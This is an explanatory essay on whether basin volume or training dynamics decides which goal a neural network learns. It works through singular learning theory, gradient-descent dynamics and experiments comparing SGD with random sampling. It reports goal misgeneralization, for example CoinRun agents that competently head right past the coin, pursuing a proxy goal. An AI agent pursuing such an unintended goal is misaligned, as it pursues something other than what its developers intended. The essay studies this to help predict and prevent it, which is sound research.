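# Testing whether basin volume or training dynamics predicts the goals a network learns

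## Why equal training performance leaves a network's goal open

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well on a set of examples. Large networks have far more weights than the examples can determine, so many different settings of the weights reach the same training performance. Networks with different settings can behave differently off-distribution, meaning on inputs or in situations unlike those they trained on. If they are systems that take actions, they can pursue different goals. Researchers disagree about what determines the setting in which training ends. Some think it depends on how common each kind of setting is, since one kind may be far more common than another in the space of possible weights. Others think it depends on the training process, including where it started, what the network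 learned first, how fast the weights changed and when training stopped.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a simple platform video game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and collecting the coin earns the only reward. A program generates the levels, so new ones can be made as needed.

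In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game with reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts the agent to increase that reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents became good at getting there. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

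The reward was correct, since agents received it only for getting the coin. But in the training levels, an agent that headed for the coin and an agent that headed right did equally well. "Move right" was a proxy goal, meaning that an agent pursuing it got full reward in training even though it wasn't the intended goal.

The experiment distinguishes two kinds of failure that would both produce a low score. If an agent dies or gets stuck, its capabilities have failed. If it competently reaches the wrong place, it has kept its skills off-distribution but used them for something other than the intended goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. They consider this potentially more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents.

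When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere at test time. Training data can therefore determine which of two goals the agent learns, provided that someone has thought to separate them. A complicated task may have a great many proxy goals, and nobody has a complete list of them.

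### What "goal" means in an experiment

An agent's goal here means the option it reliably pursues in probe situations, so the experiments do not require software to want anything. A probe situation is a test situation where two candidate goals, indistinguishable in training, call for different behavior. For example, a level with the coin in the middle can test whether an agent's goal is "reach the coin" or "move right".

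It does not, however, distinguish "move right" from "go to the end wall". To separate those two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through it and kept moving right. Their training algorithm builds two components, one that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. In the same test, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different proxies. Inferring the goal from behavior avoids having to decide which component has the "real" one.

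In another of their experiments, neither choice was obviously right. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way). The agent usually followed color over shape, although training had rewarded both together and given no reason to prefer either.

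A probe that measures success rates needs a comparison with an agent that ignores the object being tested. In a later study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent still got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Coins often lie on the agent's way, and the remaining gap may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The experimenters also saw the standard agent move right past the coin.

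Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal criterion, which compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule with no aim. If the first explains the path better and the agent earns little of the intended reward, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The method requires a prior probability for every possible objective, and the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In practice, experimenters compare a few named candidate objectives.

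### The vocabulary of training

The loss measures how badly a network does on its training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each adjustment from a small batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The software draws the weights' starting values, called the initialization, at random. A number called the seed determines the random draws, which usually also set the order of the batches, called the data order. Two runs that differ only in seed therefore typically start from different weights and process the examples in a different order.

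Each complete setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. A basin is a connected region of that space in which the training loss is low. A prior is a probability distribution over weights, chosen before looking at any data. A common choice is the distribution used to set the starting weights. Basin volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior fall in the basin.

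Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that large networks reach zero training error even when the labels are pure noise. A network that flexible could fit a set of real examples and do almost anything on other inputs. Trained networks nevertheless tend to do well on new examples from the same source, so something besides the data must be selecting among the parameter settings that fit. Langosco and colleagues attribute this selection to the inductive biases "of the model and training algorithm". The dispute is over which of the two, the model or the training algorithm, has more influence on the selection.

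### Volume or path

The degeneracy account holds that SGD finds much the same kind of network as you would get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data, because networks of that kind occupy most of the volume of weight space that fits the data. The random search itself would take far too long for a large network and a realistic dataset. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) is an early statement of this view. It compares how often SGD arrives at a given function with that function's probability under the posterior, the distribution that results from reweighting a prior by how well each setting of the weights fits the data. The two agreed closely enough for Mingard and colleagues to conclude that SGD behaves "to first order" like random sampling conditioned on the data. They treat the effects of batch size, learning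 rate and choice of optimizer as second-order corrections.

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues described the idea in terms of basins and named it the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the bias of neural networks may come from "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" of weight space, as quoted by Scherlis and Belrose in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025).

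Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, suggests that volumes differ so much because of degeneracy, which means that the loss changes little or not at all along some directions in weight space. Daniel Murfet, who works on applying the theory to deep learning, gives a toy example in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In it, a loss has ten weights, but only eight affect it near the minimum. The other two can vary freely, so the best settings form a two-dimensional sheet instead of the single point they would form if all ten weights mattered. Different solutions to the same task can leave different amounts of freedom, and a Bayesian learner trades off that freedom against accuracy.

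In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. With limited data, a simple solution that fits slightly worse can outweigh a complex one that fits better, and the simple solution may be the misaligned one. All of this is mathematics about Bayesian learning, and they present the claim that SGD behaves similarly as a hypothesis. Murfet also told Filan that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to SGD.

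The dynamics account starts from the fact that SGD moves by local steps rather than sampling solutions, so what it can reach depends on where it has been. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) says the prevailing explanation of why networks generalize is that SGD contributes a bias of its own. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues for this view at length. The choice of optimizer can affect more than speed because a neural network's loss landscape has many minima. Early in training, when the weights still jump between basins, different optimizers can lead to different minima.

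To illustrate this, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three pixel-scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Networks trained with an optimizer called Shampoo developed internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from SGD or AdamW, another common optimizer. They also forgot less of the earlier tasks. The researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, and how much a network forgets is quite different from what goal it learns. Still, the optimizers produced different kinds of networks from the same architecture, data and starting weights.

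Theory supports the dynamics account in models simple enough to analyze. In deep diagonal linear networks, the solution depends on the initialization and a correction that involves the step size and the entire trajectory of the weights, according to *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026). The experiments in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) also support this account. Very small learning rates may favor solutions with a simple structure, and the bias changes as the rate increases. These experiments cover only gradient descent on the full dataset, without the noise of small batches. Peleg and Hein compare SGD with random sampling more directly in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). Widening a network improved the generalization of networks trained by SGD but mostly left randomly sampled ones unaffected,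 which would be odd if SGD were only a fast way of sampling.

Mingard and colleagues allow for second-order effects of the optimizer, and Pascanu and colleagues want the learning algorithm to be treated as a cause alongside architecture and data. Both accept that the optimizer matters but disagree about how much, and the answer could differ between properties of a network. An effect that changes test accuracy by a fraction of a percent would ordinarily count as second-order, yet the same effect might decide whether an agent goes for the gem or the line.

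The coin agent's behavior fits both the volume and the training-dynamics explanations. Langosco and colleagues report that its behavior was consistent across multiple seeds, as expected if "move right" had more volume. But those runs shared a training algorithm, and "move right" appears to be easier to learn than "reach the coin". The seeds would also agree if every run learned the easier rule first and then received no training signal to change it.

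### Why a held-out test cannot decide

Trained networks are usually tested on held-out examples from the same source as their training data. In CoinRun, these are new levels with the coin at the right end, where the proxy goal and the intended goal earn the same score. Adding more such levels does not help tell the two goals apart, however varied the obstacles. Levine makes the general point that if two mechanisms agree across the training distribution, no test from that distribution can distinguish them.

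Researchers developed both accounts largely to explain good held-out performance. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by the labels it gives to a set of test images. Pakman and colleagues state the volume hypothesis in terms of generalization error, and they remark that "generalizing well" depends on what one tests afterwards, not on the training set alone. A close match between SGD and random sampling on held-out accuracy would therefore leave open whether they also match on goals. To test this for the coin agent, one would compare the volume of weight settings that make it move right with the volume of those that make it go to the coin, then compare that ratio with how often training produces each behavior. One can measure that frequency only in probe situations.

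### What depends on the answer

If basin volume determines which goal a network learns, one could in principle forecast that goal from the architecture and training data before training, and change the data if the forecast was bad. This would fit current practice, since Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that most alignment techniques work by shaping the data distribution. However, Levine notes that nothing in singular learning theory guarantees that the favored solution is the intended behavior rather than a shortcut that imitates it.

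If training dynamics determine which goal a network learns, its architecture and data are not enough to predict that goal. Two developers could train the same network on the same examples and get agents that pursue different things. Predicting the goal would also require knowing the optimizer, the learning rate, the order of the data and the stopping time, and perhaps even the seed. Developers could also adjust these settings to influence the goal. Pascanu and colleagues propose designing optimizers to reach solutions with chosen properties, which could be useful for large pretrained models whose architecture is already fixed. Researchers cannot yet forecast the goal from either basin volume or training dynamics. In Levine's assessment, they observe which extrapolation gradient descent selects only after training, and the question is open even for a one-dimensional version of the coin game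 and a network two units wide.

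## What the two accounts predict and where they disagree

An experiment can decide between the degeneracy account and the dynamics account only where they predict different results for the same network and data. Each account is precise only in an idealized setting. The degeneracy account is precise for Bayesian learning from many examples, and the dynamics account is precise for gradient descent near a minimum of the loss or in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

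### Measuring degeneracy

When training ends at a minimum of the loss, some nearby settings of the weights have a loss within a small tolerance ε of that minimum. The volume of these settings shrinks as ε shrinks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, as the exponent in this relationship. For small ε, the volume is proportional to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). A more degenerate minimum has a lower λ, so the volume around it shrinks more slowly.

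Levine works through two small cases. The first has loss w², with a single weight w between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε when w is within √ε of zero, which is an interval of length 2√ε, so the exponent λ is 1/2. The second has loss a²b², with two weights between −1 and 1. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. The region around the cross where the loss is below ε has area of order √ε·log(1/ε), so λ is again 1/2, even with two weights. The extra logarithm comes from the point where the arms cross and corresponds to a second number, the multiplicity, which is 2 here and 1 for w².

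For comparison, the loss a² + b² is zero at only one point, and its λ is 1. At a tolerance of 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square is good enough under a²b², against about 0.008% under a² + b². An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights has λ = d/2, or one half per weight, and adding weights that don't affect the loss leaves λ unchanged.

Nobody can calculate λ by hand for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near the trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They checked the estimates on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the correct values are known from theory.

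### From volume to a preference between solutions

Theorists express a Bayesian learner's tradeoff between fit and volume as a free energy, F, which is the negative logarithm of a region's total weight in the posterior before normalization. The region with the lowest free energy gets the largest share of the posterior. Around a minimum with loss L, after n examples, Watanabe's formula is approximately

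F ≈ nL + λ log n

where log is the natural logarithm and L is the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct outputs. The second term comes from the volume. With n examples, a setting loses most of its posterior weight once its average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The settings within that tolerance have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of this is λ log n.

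When two solutions have equal loss, as a proxy goal and the intended goal do if training does not separate them, the nL terms cancel. The posterior odds in favor of the more degenerate one, which has the lower λ, are then about n raised to the power of the difference in λ. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 100,000 to 1, and a difference of 1/2 gives odds of 316 to 1. More data of the same kind would strengthen the preference, so if the proxy goal had the lower λ, collecting more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would make a Bayesian learner more likely to acquire that goal.

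If the more degenerate solution fits slightly worse, let δλ be its advantage in λ and δL its disadvantage in loss. The two free energies are equal when n·δL = δλ·log n, so the preference switches to the better-fitting solution at a critical sample size n* given by

n*/log n* = δλ/δL

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss. For δλ = 10 and δL = 0.01, n* is about 9,100. The formula's odds switch abruptly around that point, from about 19,000 to 1 in favor of the more degenerate solution at 8,000 examples to about 2,700 to 1 against it at 10,000.

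*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives λ and loss values for a tiny but real network that can arrange features as a pentagon or a hexagon. The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. If these losses are average negative log-probabilities, the formula predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 examples. A variant of the pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.06180), so the formula never favors it over the hexagon. Gradient descent could still linger at this variant, because the gradient there is zero.

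The formula keeps only the terms that grow fastest with n. It leaves out a term that depends on the multiplicity and grows like log log n, as well as terms that stay bounded. The bounded terms include the effects of the prior and of the curvature of the loss. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a switch.

How much this matters depends on the size of δλ. In the example with δλ = 10, a prior that favored the more degenerate solution by an extra factor of 150 would move the switch only from about 9,100 examples to about 9,700. But in the equal-loss example with odds of 316 to 1, a prior that favored the less degenerate solution by the same factor would reduce the odds to about 2 to 1. A small difference in λ is therefore a weak basis for predicting what even a Bayesian learner will do.

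### How gradient descent moves along each direction

Near a minimum, the loss along a given direction is roughly ½h(w − w*)², where w is the weight, w* is its best value and h is the curvature. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ηh. After T small steps, the weight has covered about 1 − exp(−ηhT) of the original distance. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same law for a network's predictions. The law is exact for linear regression trained in very small steps, and it also holds for certain infinitely wide networks.

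Training can converge at very different speeds in different directions. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weights have essentially converged along a direction of curvature 1 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, they have covered 63% of the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature 0.01, but only 1% along one of curvature 0.0001. The effect of the starting weights fades at the same rates, so the seed's influence disappears quickly in steep directions and persists in nearly flat ones. In the linear model of *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026), the solution includes the initial weights, multiplied in each direction by a decaying exponential.

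In a network with several layers, progress on a feature also depends on how much of it the network has already learned. Levine describes a solvable case with two weight matrices multiplied together. The learned strength a of a feature grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a), where s is the feature's strength in the data. Growth is slow while a is small, so the network learns features one at a time, strongest first. If two features both start at a = 0.001, the one with s = 1 reaches half its final strength after about 3.5 time units, and the one with s = 0.5 after about 6.2. A run that stops at 5 has mostly learned the first feature and little of the second. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) similarly concludes that, for matrices learned as products, early stopping gives a low-rank solution (roughly, one built from few independent components) whose rank depends on when training stops.

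Learning one feature early can also slow the learning of others. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, where an example contributes less to the gradient as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. With two classes, the contribution is proportional to 0.5 when the network is undecided and to about 0.007 when its log-odds for the correct class reach 5. If one feature is enough to classify the examples confidently, little gradient remains for learning another.

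*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and demonstrates it with points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate them along the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Training longer or switching the optimizer to Adam didn't change this, but penalizing the size of the network's outputs did.

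This is a natural mechanism for the dynamics account, but the theorem in *Gradient Starvation* describes the minimum of a penalized loss in a linearized network. That loss has only one minimum, so every run that converges ends there, whatever it learned first. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the order of learning matters. Order can have a lasting effect only if training stops before it converges or the loss has more than one point where training can converge.

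### An illustration with one nearly flat direction

In a hypothetical example, a network has one weight, w, whose best value is 2. The loss has curvature h = 0.00001 in w. The prior and the initialization are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The network trains on n = 100,000 examples with learning rate η = 0.1. Its off-distribution behavior flips when w exceeds 1. For instance, an agent might head right when w is below 1 and go for the coin when w is above 1.

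The training loss reveals almost nothing about w. At w = 0, it is only 0.00002 above its minimum.

For the Bayesian learner, the prior centers on 0 with a precision (inverse variance) of 1, and the data favor 2 with a precision of nh, which is also 1. The posterior therefore centers on 1, the threshold, so the behavior has a 50% probability of flipping.

The result is different under gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, the weight has moved 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%, of the distance from its starting value to 2. It ends above 1 only if it started above about 0.89, which happens in about 19% of runs. After a million steps on the same data, it has moved 63% of the distance, so it ends above 1 if it started above about −0.72, which happens in 76% of runs.

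At about 693,000 steps, gradient descent also gives 50%, so an experimenter who compared only the frequencies at that point could not distinguish the two accounts. They could do so by checking the starting weights, because under gradient descent exactly the runs that started above 0 would flip. In a sample from the posterior, the starting weight would not predict the outcome.

The LLC cannot predict the behavior here because both behaviors lie in the same basin, where λ = 1/2. The leading-order formula also overestimates the free energy for this direction. Its λ log n term is about 5.8, while the exact free energy is about 1.3, because the likelihood is still almost flat along this direction at this sample size. So even if the LLC's prediction fails, the exact posterior could still predict the behavior correctly.

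The accounts disagree more sharply when the weight is rescaled. Suppose the network stores the weight as u = w/10, with the initialization rescaled so that w starts from the same distribution as before. The curvature along u is 100 times as large, and almost every run now reaches w = 2 within 100,000 steps. The frequency of the flipped behavior under gradient descent rises from 19% to almost 100%. The posterior stays at 50% if the prior is converted in the same way. The LLC also stays the same, because Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of variables do not affect it.

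But the degeneracy account needs a prior fixed in advance. Yao and colleagues show that stopping gradient descent at a given time is equivalent to a statistical estimate whose assumed prior variance grows with training time. In this example, the average run after 100,000 steps matches the posterior mean under a prior variance of about 0.11, and the average run after a million steps matches it under a variance of about 1.7. A theorist who chose the prior after seeing the result could match either average.

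The example also leaves out the noise from small batches. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) derives how far this noise spreads the weights. Under the paper's approximation, if the gradient noise in the flat direction has a variance equal to h, it adds only 0.01 to the variance of w after 100,000 steps, which barely changes the 19%. If the noise variance is 0.001, it adds about 1, which raises the figure to about 27%. The noise in nearly flat directions could therefore matter as much as the curvature.

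### How noise could connect the accounts

Noise is also the main reason SGD might resemble Bayesian sampling. Langevin dynamics adds random noise of a suitable size to gradient descent, and after enough time it samples from the posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as formally equivalent to such a sampler. The sampler's temperature, which sets how much a poor fit counts against a solution, is proportional to η/(nB), where B is the batch size. The derivation assumes that batches are much smaller than the dataset and that the noise changes slowly across parameter space. Its last step also treats the noise as equally strong in every direction.

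Ignashin and colleagues argue that this picture fails at realistic learning rates. In their analysis, the variance of the weights stabilizes along steep directions but keeps growing with the number of steps along nearly flat ones. They observed the same difference in vision and language networks. If the variance never stabilizes along the nearly flat directions, we have no reason to expect SGD to match the posterior there at any given stopping time. Their formula is itself an approximation and relies on an empirical relationship between gradient noise and curvature.

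*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyzes how noise could nonetheless produce a preference for degeneracy. The noise in this analysis is weak compared with the gradient, so the weights stay close to the set where the loss is zero. Within that set, they drift toward more degenerate parts. For the loss a⁴b², the minima again form a cross, but λ is 1/4 along the line a = 0 and 1/2 along the line b = 0. A process that starts on b = 0 moves toward the crossing, switches to a = 0 and stays there.

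For a²b², the two arms are equally degenerate, and the process moves to the crossing point and stops there. Gradient descent without noise and with very small steps instead keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 ends at a ≈ 0.53 and b = 0. A run reaches the crossing point only if a and b start at equal distances from zero.

Larsson's result combines elements of both accounts. The drift favors low λ, but the process ends in the most degenerate part it can reach from its starting point without leaving the set of minima. If two sets of minima are disconnected, the starting point can determine which one the process ends in. Larsson derives the motion within each part of the set but does not prove that the whole process converges to this motion. His model uses noise that is equally strong in every direction, and his theory requires a kind of smooth activation function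 that some common networks don't use.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) raises the related problem that the solution can depend on which limit is taken first, infinite training time or zero noise. If training continues forever with noise present, it reaches the posterior, and the noise can then be reduced toward zero. Removing the noise first can leave training stuck in a local minimum however long it continues. In the one-weight illustration, both orders give the same solution because there is only one basin and every run eventually reaches 2.

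When there are several basins, the chance that noise-free gradient descent ends in a particular one is the share of starting points that lead there, which may differ from the volume of the low-loss region. *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, a write-up of an eight-day project from 2022, illustrates this on a small scale. The experimenters trained networks on XOR, a task with four examples, from 150 random initializations per network size, and counted the nearly flat directions at the end of each run. They expected the highest possible count to be the most common, but the most common count was slightly lower, and the maximum became rarer in wider networks.

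That result goes against a simple version of the degeneracy account, in which training always ends in the basin with the most flat directions. It is weak evidence against the full version, because there may be many more basins with slightly fewer flat directions, and together they could hold more volume. Counting nearly flat directions also differs from measuring λ, since a direction with tiny positive curvature still contributes one half to λ.

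### Predictions for four training choices

The table gives each account in a strong form. The degeneracy column assumes that SGD has had time to sample solutions as a Bayesian learner would, and the dynamics column assumes that it has not.

| What the experimenter changes | Degeneracy account | Dynamics account |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time, with a fixed dataset | The distribution of behaviors stays the same once sampling has settled. | Behavior changes as training reaches slower directions and weaker features. A direction of curvature h takes about 1/(ηh) steps. |
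| Learning rate | A higher rate gives more weight to degenerate solutions. Only the final rate matters, relative to batch size. | A higher rate speeds up slow directions and rules out minima that are too steep. The rate early in training can have lasting effects. |
| Seed | Behaviors occur at the frequencies given by the posterior. The starting weights do not predict which run shows which behavior. | The starting weights help predict the behavior of each run, through nearly flat directions and the choice of basin. |
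| Data order | Order has no systematic effect, because the posterior depends only on the average loss over the dataset. | Order can change which feature the network learns first and therefore which ones it leaves unlearned. |

Several results that look informative are compatible with both accounts. For example, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches each gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The degeneracy account explains this as sampling at a higher temperature.

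The dynamics account also predicts that a higher learning rate leads to flatter solutions, but it explains this by stability. If the learning rate η times the curvature h exceeds 2, each step lands farther from the minimum than it started. *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalues filtering at equilibrium* (2025) proves that, for almost every learning rate and starting point, gradient descent can converge only to minima whose curvature is at most 2/η in every direction.

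The two accounts disagree when a solution is degenerate but has one steep direction. Suppose two solutions have ten weights each and equal loss. The first has curvature 50 in one direction and is flat in the other nine, so its λ is 1/2. The second has curvature 1 in all ten directions, so its λ is 5. The leading-order formula gives the first about n^4.5 times the weight of the second. But gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 cannot converge to the first, because its curvature of 50 exceeds the limit of 20 at that learning rate.

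Disagreement between seeds is as ambiguous as the coin agent's consistency across them, because the posterior may be split between two behaviors. Levine reports a theorem showing that, for linear policies in a one-dimensional version of the coin game, the way the input encodes the coin's position determines which goal the policy follows, and the initialization has no effect. It is more useful to ask whether the starting weights predict which seeds produce which behavior, or whether the frequency of each behavior matches a separately estimated posterior.

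Longer training does not clearly distinguish the two accounts when every step uses fresh data. Elliott and colleagues count the examples a run has seen as the batch size times the number of steps, so more steps also mean a larger n. In the one-weight illustration with one new example per step, going from 100,000 steps to a million raises the posterior probability of the flipped behavior from 50% to 99.7%, and the gradient descent figure from 19% to 76%. On a fixed dataset of 100,000 examples, only the gradient descent figure changes.

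The same ambiguity affects learning in stages. A Bayesian learner switches from simpler solutions to more accurate ones as n passes successive critical sizes, and the two-matrix network described by Levine also adds features one at a time. Evidence that learning happens in stages is therefore not enough to establish the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each sudden transition in training corresponds to a switch of this kind in the posterior. To distinguish the two accounts, one could train for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes, or for different numbers of steps on the same dataset. The leading-order formula places the switch at n*, which doesn't depend on the number of steps, whereas in the gradient descent equations the timing depends on ηT.

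## Networks found by random sampling compared with trained ones

If basin volume determines where training ends, networks that are drawn at random from the prior and fit the training data should behave like trained ones. These networks are a sample from the posterior, so any systematic difference between them and networks trained on the same data must come from the training process.

Finding networks by random sampling takes a lot of compute. A classifier that guesses at random labels 32 two-class examples correctly about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each further example doubles the number of tries needed. Researchers have so far either kept to tiny datasets or estimated the posterior indirectly.

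### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images. In their main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a million networks from different random starts, stopped each one after its first pass through the data without a classification error, and counted how often each function appeared. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes the functions that randomly drawn networks compute when their layers are infinitely wide.

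There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images with two classes, and a large enough network could produce any of them while fitting the training data. Yet the same few tens of labelings made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two methods typically agreed on a labeling's probability to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

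The agreement is a little less remarkable than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, and that some images are much harder than others. In that case, 100 error rates, one per image, determine the probability of every function. The two methods then match if they agree on which images are hard, as two quite different learners might.

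Some effects that Mingard and colleagues call second-order are still sizable. With the Adam optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so volume alone cannot account for the change.

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic argument for why SGD would reproduce the posterior. The volumes of different functions can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The set of starting points from which training reaches a function probably varies in size too, but other influences on its size are unlikely to cancel such large differences in volume. The match between SGD and the posterior should therefore weaken when the volumes are closer together. To test this, they gave 20% of the training images random labels, which makes the posterior less lopsided. SGD's test error was then 13.4%, compared with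 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still held 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but they accounted for only 24.3% of the training runs.

This matters for goals because nobody knows how much their volumes differ. If "move right" has 10^100 times the volume of "reach the coin", the heuristic gives good reason to expect trained agents to move right. If it has only ten times the volume, the heuristic gives hardly any reason to expect this, and a detail of the training process could determine which goal the agent learns.

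The Gaussian process is also an approximation of the real posterior. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to keep the approximation close, but Pakman and colleagues object that such results don't directly apply to finite networks.

### Guess and Check

In *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled finite networks directly. Their procedure, Guess and Check, draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training set and repeats until a draw classifies every example correctly. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images based on 2 to 32 training examples. A network of this size can fit so few examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the networks from Guess and Check generalized well, and the researchers judged their accuracy very similar to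 that of networks trained with SGD.

Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared accuracies only within each bin. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most networks from Guess and Check have a higher loss. They also had to rescale the loss, since multiplying the weights of a correct network by a large number lowers its loss without changing its classifications.

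For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues switched from random sampling to searches that don't use gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping the changes that helped. The networks found this way also generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. As Chiang and colleagues concede, this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a local search takes a path through weight space just as SGD does.

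Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced much of the agreement to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized SGD, with weights drawn between −1 and 1. Weights of that size are large for such a network and make its outputs large too. Once the network classifies every example correctly, its loss and gradient are close to zero, so SGD stops making progress while the training examples are still close to the boundary between the classes. For each method, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialization, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy stayed the same, because rescaling a layer of this kind of network does not change its classifications.

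The results also depended on how the loss was rescaled. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. Peleg and Hein divided it by the steepest rate at which the output changed with the input, measured at the training and test images. Within a loss bin, wider networks found by Guess and Check were more accurate under the original scaling but less accurate under the new one. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy over all networks that fit the training data, which needs no scaling.

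A defender of the volume hypothesis could reply that averaging is unfair, because Guess and Check accepts any network that gets the training examples right, however narrowly, while SGD goes on lowering the loss afterwards. Peleg and Hein partly addressed this by comparing networks with similar losses. After one pass through the data, well-initialized SGD networks had losses comparable to those from Guess and Check, and within the same loss bin they were still more accurate. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from Guess and Check networks, and test accuracy improved in almost every case, although these networks already fitted the training data perfectly. So the networks that generalize best take up a small part of the volume that fits the training data, and SGD finds them despite this.

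Depth had a different effect from width. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check, while SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, which fits the degeneracy account. All of these experiments used at most 32 training examples.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured how much weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance, using a method physicists use to estimate how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a given energy. In both cases, the possibilities are too numerous to list, and the interesting ones are too rare to find by chance. For a small network that classified points on a spiral, most of the volume at very low training loss belonged to networks with very high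 test accuracy, and accuracy rose with depth.

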